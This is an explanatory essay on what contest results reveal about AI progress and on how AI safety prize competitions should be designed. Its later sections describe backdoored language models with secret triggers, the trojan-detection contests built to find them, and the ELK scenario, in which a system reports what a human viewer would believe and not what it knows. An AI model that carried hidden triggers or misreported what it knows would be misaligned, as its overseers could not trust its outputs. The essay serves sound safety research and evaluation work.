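In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed publicly about how likely an AI was to win gold at the olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms of their bet. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold in any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano thought bronze or silver much more likely, at perhaps 20%. The 2025 results settled the bet in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano conceded.

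Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If the bet tests their views, an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Even the factor of two may be too much, because Christiano acknowledged that neither man had thought very carefully about the question.

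Christiano wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his other forecasts, which was more useful than just giving odds on the medal. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in what AI can do, from 30% to about 50%. These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3, somewhat higher than the ratio for the company video in the laundry example and much lower than the ratio for the blind test. They also imply that four years without a gold medal should have lowered his 25% forecast only to about 24%, because he already expected no gold.

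Writing the numbers down beforehand makes it harder to decide, after a surprise, that the result was obvious all along or that it changes everything. Christiano also listed questions he could learn little about from the result, including whether trends are a good guide to the future, since theorem proving had almost no trend to break.

A commenter who had won an olympiad silver medal objected that a gold might depend on which problems came up. The commenter thought that a program built only for olympiad mathematics might have solved five of the six problems in 2015 while being nowhere near able to solve the last. That would have settled the bet but provided little evidence about AI in general. The 2025 winners were general language models, so their result was better evidence of general progress than the bet required.

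### The 2016 survey, ten years on

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. For each of 32 milestones, at least 24 of them estimated when it would be feasible. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. Seven of the milestones resemble contests.

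| Milestone | Median forecast | What happened | Early or late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | Mid-2019 | No public win by early 2023 | Late, or feasible but untried |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Start of 2020 | Pluribus, July 2019 | Half a year early |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | Mid-2022 | AlphaStar fell short in 2019 | Late, or feasible but abandoned |
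| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | Agent57, March 2020 | 5 years early |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km in a city, on two legs | Early 2028 | Lightning, April 2026 | 2 years early |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than they have played | Start of 2034 | No known program | Not yet due |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeek, November 2025 | 24 years early |

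Most of these verdicts need some judgement. Researchers have held a competition for programs that play Angry Birds, a game in which the player knocks down towers with a catapult. The best-funded laboratories seem never to have made a serious attempt. One of them could probably have succeeded within a year, in which case the researchers' forecast may have been right. Nobody can check, because the forecast was about what laboratories could do, whether or not they tried, and the public sees only their actual attempts.

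StarCraft II is harder to judge. AlphaStar outranked nearly all active players, but the milestone required beating the best. It also received information about the game as data instead of as images of the screen. DeepMind then stopped working on it, so no one knows whether another year's work would have been enough to reach the milestone.

The poker milestone looks met, since Pluribus beat strong professionals at a six-player table. A World Series of Poker event has larger tables and involves a lot of luck, but the question was only whether an AI could play well enough to win.

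Grace (2020) concluded in *Atari early* that the survey's milestone for "all Atari games" was more likely than not feasible by 2020. The median researcher had given it a 10% chance of happening by 2021, although only 19 people answered that version of the question. DeepMind's program Agent57 had beaten a human baseline at all 57 games in the usual test set. There are hundreds of Atari games, but other researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from a longer list, so Grace thought success would probably carry over to the rest. For at least 49 games, the baseline came from professional testers, who had practised for only about two hours and were not top players.

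No robot has raced the world's best runners over 5 km. But at its average speed in the Beijing half-marathon, Lightning would cover that distance in just under 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of a little under 13. Although Lightning needed help after a fall, the survey question was only about speed, so the milestone looks feasible.

Grace and colleagues made the Go question hard because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before their survey began. They told the researchers they surveyed that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. The question tests how efficiently a program learns, which neither the 2016 match nor any later championship measured.

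DeepSeek reported that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a yearly mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. The best student scored 90. The model might have seen those problems in training, but the olympiad scores and research proofs of 2026 leave little doubt that the ability is real.

Of the six milestones other than Go, four arrived before their median dates and two did not. This is about what well-judged medians would produce, since half of all events should come early. But the errors differed greatly in size. The forecasts for games were off by a few years, while the forecast for mathematics was off by about 25 years. Public contests also gave the clearest warning in mathematics, because the 2024 olympiad result came within a point of gold when the survey's date for the Putnam was still 26 years away.

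The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. When they asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is logically much the same question, the answer was 122 years. A forecast that shifts by 77 years with the wording is a very unreliable starting point for any update.

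### Raj Reddy's list from 1988

Raj Reddy's list of grand challenges, which included the champion chess machine, is a second sample fixed in advance, with a thirty-year deadline. The challenges were goals rather than forecasts with probabilities, but they still show how much one can infer from an early success about the rest of a list. Mani reviewed the six explicit challenges in spring 2021, three years after the deadline.

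Of Reddy's goals, Mani marked only the chess machine as complete. A translating telephone was mostly done, thanks to free smartphone apps, although technical language and figures of speech still caused trouble. Reddy had also wanted a car that avoided accidents well enough to cut the death rate by 80 to 90%. American road deaths per mile travelled fell by 51% between 1988 and 2018, but seat belts, airbags and less drunk driving account for part of that.

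In mathematics, Mani found only minor discoveries by machines and said that a major new result would be a significant step. The AI proofs of 2026 provided such a result, eight years after the deadline. Reddy also wanted systems that could learn from a physics textbook and answer the questions in it, or watch a mechanic assemble an appliance and then do the same. Mani's best example for the textbook challenge was a program that scored over 90% on multiple-choice science questions without diagrams for 13- and 14-year-olds. Language models can now answer questions from a first-year physics book, but most robots still can't learn to assemble an appliance by watching a mechanic. Work has barely started on the last challenge, a space factory that makes nearly all its own parts from local materials.

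Deep Blue won more than twenty years before Reddy's deadline. A forecaster who concluded that the other items on the list would also come early would have been wrong about all of them except perhaps the translating telephone. Mani suggests that researchers had concentrated on narrow, well-defined tasks, where progress is easier. Chess was the narrowest task on the list, so success there should have barely changed forecasts for the others (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

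### When does an event add something to the trend?

Imagine a yearly contest in which the best score has been rising by ten points a year and reached 60 last time. If that continues, the next score should be about 70, give or take 5. If progress has doubled in speed, it should be about 80, again give or take 5. For a new score *x*, with errors that follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio in favour of faster progress is

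exp{[(*x* − 70)² − (*x* − 80)²]/50}.

A score of 85 gives a ratio of 55, which is very strong evidence for faster progress. A score of 75 gives a ratio of exactly 1, which is no evidence either way. A score of 72 gives a ratio of 0.3, so it counts against faster progress even though it is a new record.

Most contests don't have such a clear history, and people can disagree about what the trend predicted. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* tried to settle this before the 2025 olympiad. It warned that a medal is an unreliable measure because the threshold depends on how students do, and the problems that are hard for machines differ from those that are hard for students. It gave Google's specialised system AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, but only a 5% chance of doing anything creative. It also gave a 5% chance that a general language model would produce a creative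 solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the hardest.

Two language models then solved five of the six problems, so each must have solved problem 3 or problem 6. According to the preview, this had a 5% chance of happening. Yet three weeks later, Epoch AI argued that the result was uninformative because AI could already solve problems that hard.

That argument is convincing about creativity but less convincing about language models' ability to write proofs. Before the olympiad, the best public models could reliably solve only two of six problems on a similar American exam, and an unreleased model had solved a third problem. Epoch AI had said beforehand that solving problem 3 or 6 would, at a minimum, mean a leap in proof-writing. It was right to recommend looking at the solutions instead of the medal, but the solutions were more informative than its later verdict acknowledged.

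### How often technology jumps ahead

A surprising event might be a break in the trend, so it helps to know how common such breaks are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated until 2020, measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

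The researchers studied 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Twenty contained at least one jump of more than ten years. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one of these. But the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so that share is an upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate review of 50 technologies, estimates that about four would contain a jump that large and clear, assuming that a third of the 12 big jumps it found would survive closer study.

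The ImageNet contest, the only other AI trend that AI Impacts examined, had no jump of ten years, as with the chess ratings. ImageNet's best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points in 2011 and by 10.5 in 2012, when AlexNet won. On a straight-line trend, the 2012 fall was 4.4 years of progress in one year, or a jump of 3.4 years. It changed the whole field, so a jump can matter even when it is far below the ten-year cut-off. The trend is also uncertain because it rests on only two years of earlier results.

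How much a forecast should move also depends on the kind of measure. Jumps appeared in 13 of 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of six that came closer to measuring how well the product did its job. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Assuming steady growth, it was roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. Its owners never filled its holds, it lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. Its designer showed what was possible for someone willing to pay for it, as did the builders of several machines made to beat champions.

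Only one of Grace's ten large jumps involved a prize. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown, competing for a Daily Mail prize, made the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, by a shorter route than Lindbergh's. They travelled about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster for 16 years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then jumped because it reflected all those years of improvement at once.

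Gold medals and finish lines can make steady progress look sudden. An AI system that improves steadily from solving one problem to solving five wins nothing for most of that time, then wins gold. Forecasters can sometimes predict such a jump by tracking the factors behind it separately. Grace makes this point about the first intercontinental missiles, which had to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Once rockets were improving faster than aircraft, a leap in the speed record was predictable.

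### Contests, capability indexes and open-world evaluations

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which gives a forecaster a longer trend than any single test can. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because different models share some benchmarks, the method can compare two models that never took the same test. It fixes the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large set of questions modelled on Winograd schemas.

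The best models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% range 0.45 to 0.67), which is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test how well this trend extrapolates, the team forecast the following year using only data from before September 2024. They chose that date to make the test as hard as possible, since models that reason at length appeared just afterward. The forecast was only slightly too low. This is one test, but forecasters could not make even this kind of forecast from a medal or a match result.

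The index is much less reliable as an alarm. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations of steady progress, on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.6. That would raise a 20% probability of acceleration to about 40%, so a forecaster would still need other evidence. In the real data, progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, just short of the team's threshold for an alarm.

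An index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks, and one number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's models did better on coding than the index predicted and worse on a test with images, while some of Google's did the reverse. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the method can't distinguish a test that is slightly too hard from one that is far too hard, and it tends to overestimate the difficulty. In that case, a contest with fresh problems can be more informative, if people examine which problems the machine solved.

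Open-world evaluations give a third kind of evidence. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for long, realistic tasks that researchers run only a few times and study closely, as with the agent that published an iPhone app. Researchers may step in when an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA, blocks the agent. In a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the same obstacle would count as a failure and make the agent look less capable than it is. Benchmarks can also overstate an agent's ability, because developers can train on any task defined precisely enough to be scored automatically.

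These evaluations are expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 having its agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, that could handle the core of the Linux operating system. Few groups could afford to repeat that a hundred times, so the evaluations can't rank similar models or measure reliability. Repeating a task a year later doesn't give a reliable trend, since the agent may find more help online. Forecasters can still learn where the agent got stuck and whether the remaining obstacles look fundamental or easy to remove.

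The index is the best starting point for most questions about timing, because it provides a rate of progress and an error range. A contest result should move the forecast only to the extent that it differs from what that rate implied. An open-world evaluation is more useful for judging whether something will soon be possible at all, or what might delay its use.

The three kinds of evidence often overlap. A single new model may win a mathematics medal, raise the index and finish a long programming task, all because of one improvement in training. Suppose each result alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent gives 8, which would raise a 30% forecast to 77%. If all three results reflect the same improvement, the combined ratio is closer to 2 and the forecast should rise to about 46%.

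## How should prize competitions for AI safety be designed?

A prize for AI safety should pay for a narrow result that the organisers can check against answers hidden from entrants. A win is good evidence for a method only if a method that doesn't work would rarely win. Grants are better suited to open-ended safety research.

AI safety research is work to prevent AI systems from causing harm through mistakes, misuse or aims their makers did not intend. Prizes for it have been small. First prize alone in DARPA's 2025 cyber-defence final was $4 million, more than 14 times what any prize in this table paid out.

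| Prize | Money paid | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–19 | About $50,000 | 99 in four rounds | 17 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | $274,000 | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $55,000 of $250,000 | 99 in two rounds | 11 |
| SafeBench, 2024–25 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 |

### What past safety prizes produced

The AI Alignment Prize rewarded work on making AI systems do what people intend. Entries fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the fourth. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* attributes the drop to a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time. A prize for good recent work may also go mostly to people who would have done the work anyway.

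In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the unsolved problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond still in place. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if its trainers rewarded answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to report what a person watching the video would believe.

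The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged entries to its ELK competition by looking for counterexamples, because nobody had a solution to compare them with. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training method won at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described. A promising idea that was new to ARC could win $50,000.

Some entrants proposed penalising a system whose answers change abruptly when the world has changed only slightly. For example, in a series of ten thefts, the screen might go up faster each time, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest system would give much the same answer about the ninth and tenth thefts, while a system that imitates a human viewer would suddenly switch to saying that the diamond is safe. ARC countered that a system might describe the world internally in something like sentences. Adding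 "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but reverses its meaning, so a small change inside the system need not mean a small change in the world.

According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the first 30 proposals came from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. By the end, ARC had awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, all below the maximum on offer. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards, and warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. The rules also allowed ARC to publish new counterexamples during the contest, which later entrants had to overcome, so an idea that won in January might not have won in February.

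ARC had said that a major purpose of the contest was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute. At about $1,400 per proposal, it may have been a reasonable way to do that. It was a poor way to measure progress, because winning a prize showed only that ARC needed a new argument to defeat the proposal.

The Inverse Scaling Prize had a criterion that was easier to check. Entrants submitted tasks on which larger language models perform worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually perform better, so these tasks might reveal faults in how developers train them. One winning task asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In all the worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but the final question describes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, which happens to pay off. Small models answered at random, while many larger ones consistently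 gave the wrong answer because they had learned to judge a bet by its outcome.

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes two sensible precautions. The organisers tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case a task exploited a quirk of the models available to entrants. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. Without that check, an entrant could have produced inverse scaling by swapping "true" and "false" in an easy quiz.

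The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize awarded no grand prize or second prizes, leaving $195,000 unspent, because they thought no entry had shown convincingly enough that the failure it identified would matter in real use. *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* reports that they had found no robust, major problem of long-term relevance. Keeping to a set standard makes the awards more informative, but may discourage entrants from returning.

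Many of the effects soon reversed. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests on PaLM, a family of Google models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. As the models got larger, performance fell and then rose again on six of the 11 tasks, improved on one, and was still getting worse at the largest size on only four. A single worked example in the prompt was enough to stop or reverse the decline on those four. McKenzie and colleagues reply that on three of the six "recovered" tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. The prize winners had found real failures in the models of 2022, but nobody could safely have assumed that the failures would grow.

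The winning tasks did have a later use. OpenAI reported GPT-4's good performance on the betting task when it released the model in 2023.

### Hunting for planted faults

In some contests, the organisers plant faults in models so that they know the correct answers. They train a model to behave normally unless its input contains a secret trigger, such as a certain phrase or a patch in a photograph. Researchers call this a trojan or backdoor. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists the main contests. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 used image classifiers, and at most 18 teams entered its detection task. The European Space Agency has since run a similar contest using models that forecast series of measurements.

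The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge offered $30,000 in prizes and used language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a model, ten for each of 100 target sentences. They gave entrants all the target sentences and the triggers for 20 of them, and asked them to find the remaining triggers. Half of the score measured how closely the guesses matched the planted triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other half measured whether the guesses made the model produce the target sentences.

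Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best entries scored only about 0.16 on matching the planted triggers, and that random sentences similar to the known triggers did about as well. The other half of the score, for producing the target output, was much easier because many inputs besides the planted ones produced it. An entry with a perfect score on that half and 0.16 on matching would have averaged 0.58, so a method could get a seemingly respectable score while finding planted triggers no better than guessing.

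The 2023 result was disappointing but useful. It showed, more clearly than an essay contest could have, that methods which seemed to work could not recover what the organisers had hidden. Other researchers later reused the challenge's target sentences to test a better detector.

### SafeBench and the contests of 2025 and 2026

SafeBench was a competition that awarded prizes for AI safety tests. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, launched it in March 2024 with funding from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences (*USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement*). The judges considered, among other things, how clearly each test assessed safety (AI Safety Newsletter, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*).

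One $50,000 first prize went to AgentDojo, which measures how well AI agents do their work and resist attacks at the same time. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) notes that AgentDojo's makers had released it the year before. Another first prize went to Cybench, a set of hacking problems for testing AI agents. US government testers were using both before the awards. SafeBench therefore picked useful work, but there is little reason to think it led to the creation of either test.

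The most recent contest, Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, ran from September to 30 November 2026 and has no results yet. Entrants wrote programs to predict whether an AI system would answer a given question correctly, without running the system. Such predictions could help people avoid relying on a system where it is likely to fail. Top teams get publicity and authorship of a paper instead of cash.

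Some companies also pay people to defeat their models' safeguards, so that they can repair the weaknesses before someone misuses them.

### Why safety often has no answer key

Safety is harder to judge than a chess result or a protein measurement because it depends partly on which harms people care about, how much risk they will accept, and how the system behaves in situations that no test has covered. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this makes safety a different kind of question from capability. People have to agree on the criteria through discussion, and nobody has shown that better benchmark scores mean real progress on safety the way they often did for capability.

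Planting faults avoids much, but not all, of this problem. A program trained on ordinary photographs may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker might be able to exploit that. Because nobody planted anything, the answer key lists the program as clean, and a detector that flags what may be a real weakness loses points. In the 2023 challenge, entrants similarly lost points for triggers that worked but were not the official ones.

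Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), about a contest to find trojans planted in an image classifier, acknowledges that not all real bugs will resemble them. A win therefore shows that a method can find one kind of fault, but not that a model is safe if the method finds nothing wrong with it.

### Prizes or grants?

A prize suits a problem when an outsider might solve it and the sponsor will recognise the solution. Krier and Wang cite three features that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind looks for in a problem suited to AI: a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. These features are also a fair test of whether a safety problem suits a contest. Finding faults planted in AI models has all three, since organisers can make as many faulty models as they can afford. The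 question of whether a future system will share its makers' aims lacks at least a clear measure of success.

Lotfi and colleagues argue for long-term funding of work that can't yet achieve competitive scores. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, neural networks did worse on benchmarks than a rival method, support vector machines, and many researchers abandoned them. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, so a contest in 2000 might well have funded the wrong method. But this example is remembered because the neglected approach succeeded. It supports funding a range of approaches, but it doesn't show that any particular neglected one is likely to succeed.

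Grants also help people who can't afford to work first and be paid later. A contest that requires training many language models favours companies and well-funded laboratories, because a $5,000 prize will not cover the cost.

Sponsors can combine the two. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, did so in TrojAI, a programme that started work in 2020. It paid research teams under contract and then compared their trojan detectors on hidden tests (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). Outsiders could also enter, although fewer did than the agency had hoped. DARPA did something similar when it paid the finalists in its AI cyber-defence competition in advance.

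Combining contracts with a shared test seems the best choice for the measurable parts of AI safety. The contracts keep teams working between rounds, and the test shows which methods work. For research that still lacks a measure of success, a sponsor would do better to give grants and accept that some will produce nothing.

### Proposals for government prizes

Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, counted 814 contests that American federal agencies ran between 2010 and 2020. The prizes totalled about $243 million, or 0.02% of federal spending on research and development. Only 71 of the contests, worth $21 million, were about AI. Crawford and Wulkan proposed more AI contests, on safety and security, explaining AI decisions, and cyber-defence. They said prizes should supplement long-term research funding, not replace it.

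Krier and Wang propose a federal office that would pay outside experts to build challenges and tests for neglected national problems, including understanding the inner workings of AI models. A one-year pilot would cost $50 million. Half would fund five tests at $5 million each, and the other half would cover staff, workshops and expert help.

At that price, one test would cost 20 times SafeBench's total prize money, which may be closer to what a good test costs. Krier and Wang estimate that one existing benchmark for AI agents took 3,000 hours of work, worth nearly $1 million. They would judge the pilot partly by whether leading AI companies adopt its tests, but adoption is a weak measure for safety tests in particular, because companies may prefer tests on which they do well.

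### When a 90% detector is right 8% of the time

Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty models and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones. In a contest with 1,000 models, half of them faulty, it raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct.

Now suppose a company uses the detector to check 10,000 models from outside suppliers, and one in a hundred is faulty. With the same error rates as before, the detector catches 90 of the 100 faulty models but also raises an alarm on 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms are correct, or about 8%.

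If *b* is the share of models that are faulty, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *a* the share of clean models on which it raises an alarm, the share of alarms that are right is

*cb*/[*cb* + *a*(1 − *b*)].

| Share of models that are faulty | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The detector can still be useful in the company's case. Of the 8,920 models it does not flag, only ten are faulty, so the chance that one of these is faulty falls from one in 100 to about one in 900. The company could also check the 1,080 flagged models with a second detector of the same quality. If the two detectors' errors were independent, about 45% of the models that both flagged would be faulty. But a natural weakness in a clean model may trigger both detectors, in which case the second adds little.

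About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI's testers built were faulty. An even split is efficient for comparing detectors but unrealistic for most buyers. One of the programme's main scores also didn't reflect this difference, because it measured the probability that a detector would rank a random faulty model above a random clean one, which doesn't depend on how common faults are. The detector in the example would score 0.9 in both cases.

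Organisers can measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, without building 99 clean models for every faulty one. They can then publish what the results would mean if one model in ten, a hundred or a thousand were faulty. Several figures are better than one because nobody knows how common planted faults are.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many clean models. If one model in a hundred is faulty and a detector catches 90% of the faulty ones, it can raise false alarms on only about 0.1% of clean models for 90% of its alarms to be right. Showing a rate that low takes about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms, by the 3/*n* rule for runs without a failure. One TrojAI round in 2024 had 12 language models in its hidden test, and two teams ranked every faulty model above every clean one. If six of the models were clean, a detector that raised no alarm on them could still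 have a false-alarm rate of up to 39%. The 24 models made for that round took up 305 gigabytes, so 3,000 would take up about 38 terabytes.

### Hidden tests that are new

A test is safest from cheating if its problems are collected after entries close. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes a programming contest that began collecting its problems only after 616 teams had submitted their systems. The sponsor promised $1 million for the first open-source system to score above 90%, and the first round's winner scored 7.5%. Limits on computing also lowered the scores, so the low result doesn't show how much older tests inflate them.

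Safety contests can do the same by planting new faults after the deadline. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common Task Method* reports the biologist Erika DeBenedictis's argument that organisers who can produce new data on demand can detect when entrants have tuned their programs to the old data. She has suggested making the ability to produce new data a standard part of scientific competitions.

TrojAI's results show why hidden test sets matter. In a round that ended in early 2021, teams had 1,007 public models to learn from. The testers kept back 288 for the main test and another 288 that they used less often. After a poor first attempt, one team's next three detectors did very well on the public models but badly on both hidden sets. Its fifth did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round's target.

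Entrants who can submit repeatedly may also learn about a hidden test from their scores. Reese and colleagues compared the two hidden sets from the same round and found no sign of this. The programme limited how often teams could submit, which probably helped. Teams' software also ran on government computers without internet access, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand.

### Scores that punish false alarms

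A contest that rewards entrants for finding faults, without penalising false alarms, will encourage them to raise too many. DARPA's AI cyber-defence contest penalised wrong submissions too lightly. Organisers of safety contests should ask the people who would investigate the alarms how many false ones they could tolerate, and set the penalty accordingly.

Repairs need a similar penalty because a repair can damage a healthy model. For programs that classify things, TrojAI scored repairs by

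[(*S*₀ − *S*₁)/*S*₀] × (*A*₁/*A*₀),

where *S*₀ and *S*₁ are how often the trigger works before and after the repair, and *A*₀ and *A*₁ are the program's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Suppose a repair cuts the trigger's success from 90% to 9%, but also cuts accuracy from 80% to 72%. Each part of the formula is then 0.9, so the score is 0.81. For a clean model, the testers set the first part to 1, so the same loss of accuracy reduces the score to 0.9. A team that "repairs" everything therefore pays for the harm it does to clean models.

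Amazon used the same principle in a 2025 tournament on the safety of AI coding models, in which each team received $250,000 in sponsorship. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that defending teams lost marks if their systems blocked too many harmless requests. Without this penalty, a system could have achieved a perfect safety record by refusing every request.

### Baselines from the organisers

Organisers should enter the simplest plausible methods themselves and publish the scores. The 2023 trojan challenge would have been much harder to interpret if nobody had known that random sentences also scored about 0.16. The SaTML contest set a more demanding standard by challenging entrants to beat the record from its organisers' earlier tests, which measured how well nine existing methods, separately and combined, helped people recognise planted faults. The organisers also planted four secret faults,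 and five teams submitted guesses about them.

Baselines matter even more when faults are rare. Stanford scores each prediction by (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the probability an entrant gives to a correct answer and *y* is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if not. Lower is better, and an entrant who always says 50% scores 0.25. This rule penalizes overconfidence, since a 99% prediction that is wrong scores 0.98. But if a contest used it for planted faults and one model in a hundred was faulty, an entrant who gave every model a 1% chance of being faulty would average an almost perfect 0.0099 without finding any faults.

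### Logs and repeat tests

A failed entry is informative only if people can tell why it failed. After DARPA's 2025 cyber-defence final, gaps in the teams' records often made this impossible to tell. Organisers should decide before the contest what every entry must record, including when it started and stopped each task and which errors occurred.

Organisers can prevent some software failures. TrojAI gave teams a small practice test on the official computers, so they could find crashes before the scored test, and sent each team the logs from its runs. The programme required much more software engineering than a contest in which teams run their own tests, but a crash was less likely to be mistaken for a scientific result.

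TrojAI's testers could also rerun old detectors, because the official test required each entry to be a complete program with a standard interface. They ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the models from the other two. Some detectors did well in their own round but badly in the others. One group's entries worked on a wider range of models with each new round, which scores from a single round could not have shown.

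The reversals after the Inverse Scaling Prize are another reason to repeat tests. A sponsor could pay half of a prize at once and the rest a year later if the method still works on new models. Delaying payment makes more sense for detectors and repairs that people will keep using. It would be unfair to someone who correctly described a fault in today's models, because the description is still correct if later models don't have the fault.

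### Paying for adoption without increasing the danger

Prize money rarely covers the work of making a winning method usable. After Mayhem won DARPA's 2016 cyber contest and $2 million, the Defense Department gave its makers an $8 million contract to develop it into a product. In 2020 it awarded another $45 million to put the system on several military networks. Crawford and Wulkan recommend planning the route from prize to contract before a contest begins, so that a good entry doesn't have to wait for the government's ordinary purchasing process.

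The Defense Department wanted Mayhem for its own networks. The buyer for a detector of planted faults is less obvious, because a company that sells AI models may not want to pay for a tool that delays their release. A sponsor could reserve part of the prize money for whoever gets the winning method into regular use, much as the 1992 refrigerator prize tied payment to sales. The sponsor should also pay for maintenance, since a detector built for this year's models may fail on next year's.

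Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes Cybench as an innovative tool for evaluating AI safety, but a high score on it means an AI agent is good at hacking. Governments and companies need to know how well a model can hack before it is released. But developers can also use a public test as a target, and Krier and Wang observe that when a test becomes popular, the ability it measures improves. They present this as an advantage, which it is for most abilities but not for dangerous ones.

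The Inverse Scaling Prize had a milder form of the same problem. A model that misunderstands the word "not" is less safe and less useful, so its developer already has a reason to fix it. Prize money is better spent on problems that companies would not otherwise work on.

Organisers can reduce the risk of helping attackers by keeping the hardest tests private and giving access only to people who need to measure the danger. They can also publish overall scores without the solutions, and reward methods for detecting or preventing harm rather than methods for causing it. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the judging, so independent reviewers should see the full material. If a contest can't measure a defence without helping more people to attack, a sponsor should pay a small group to do the work privately.
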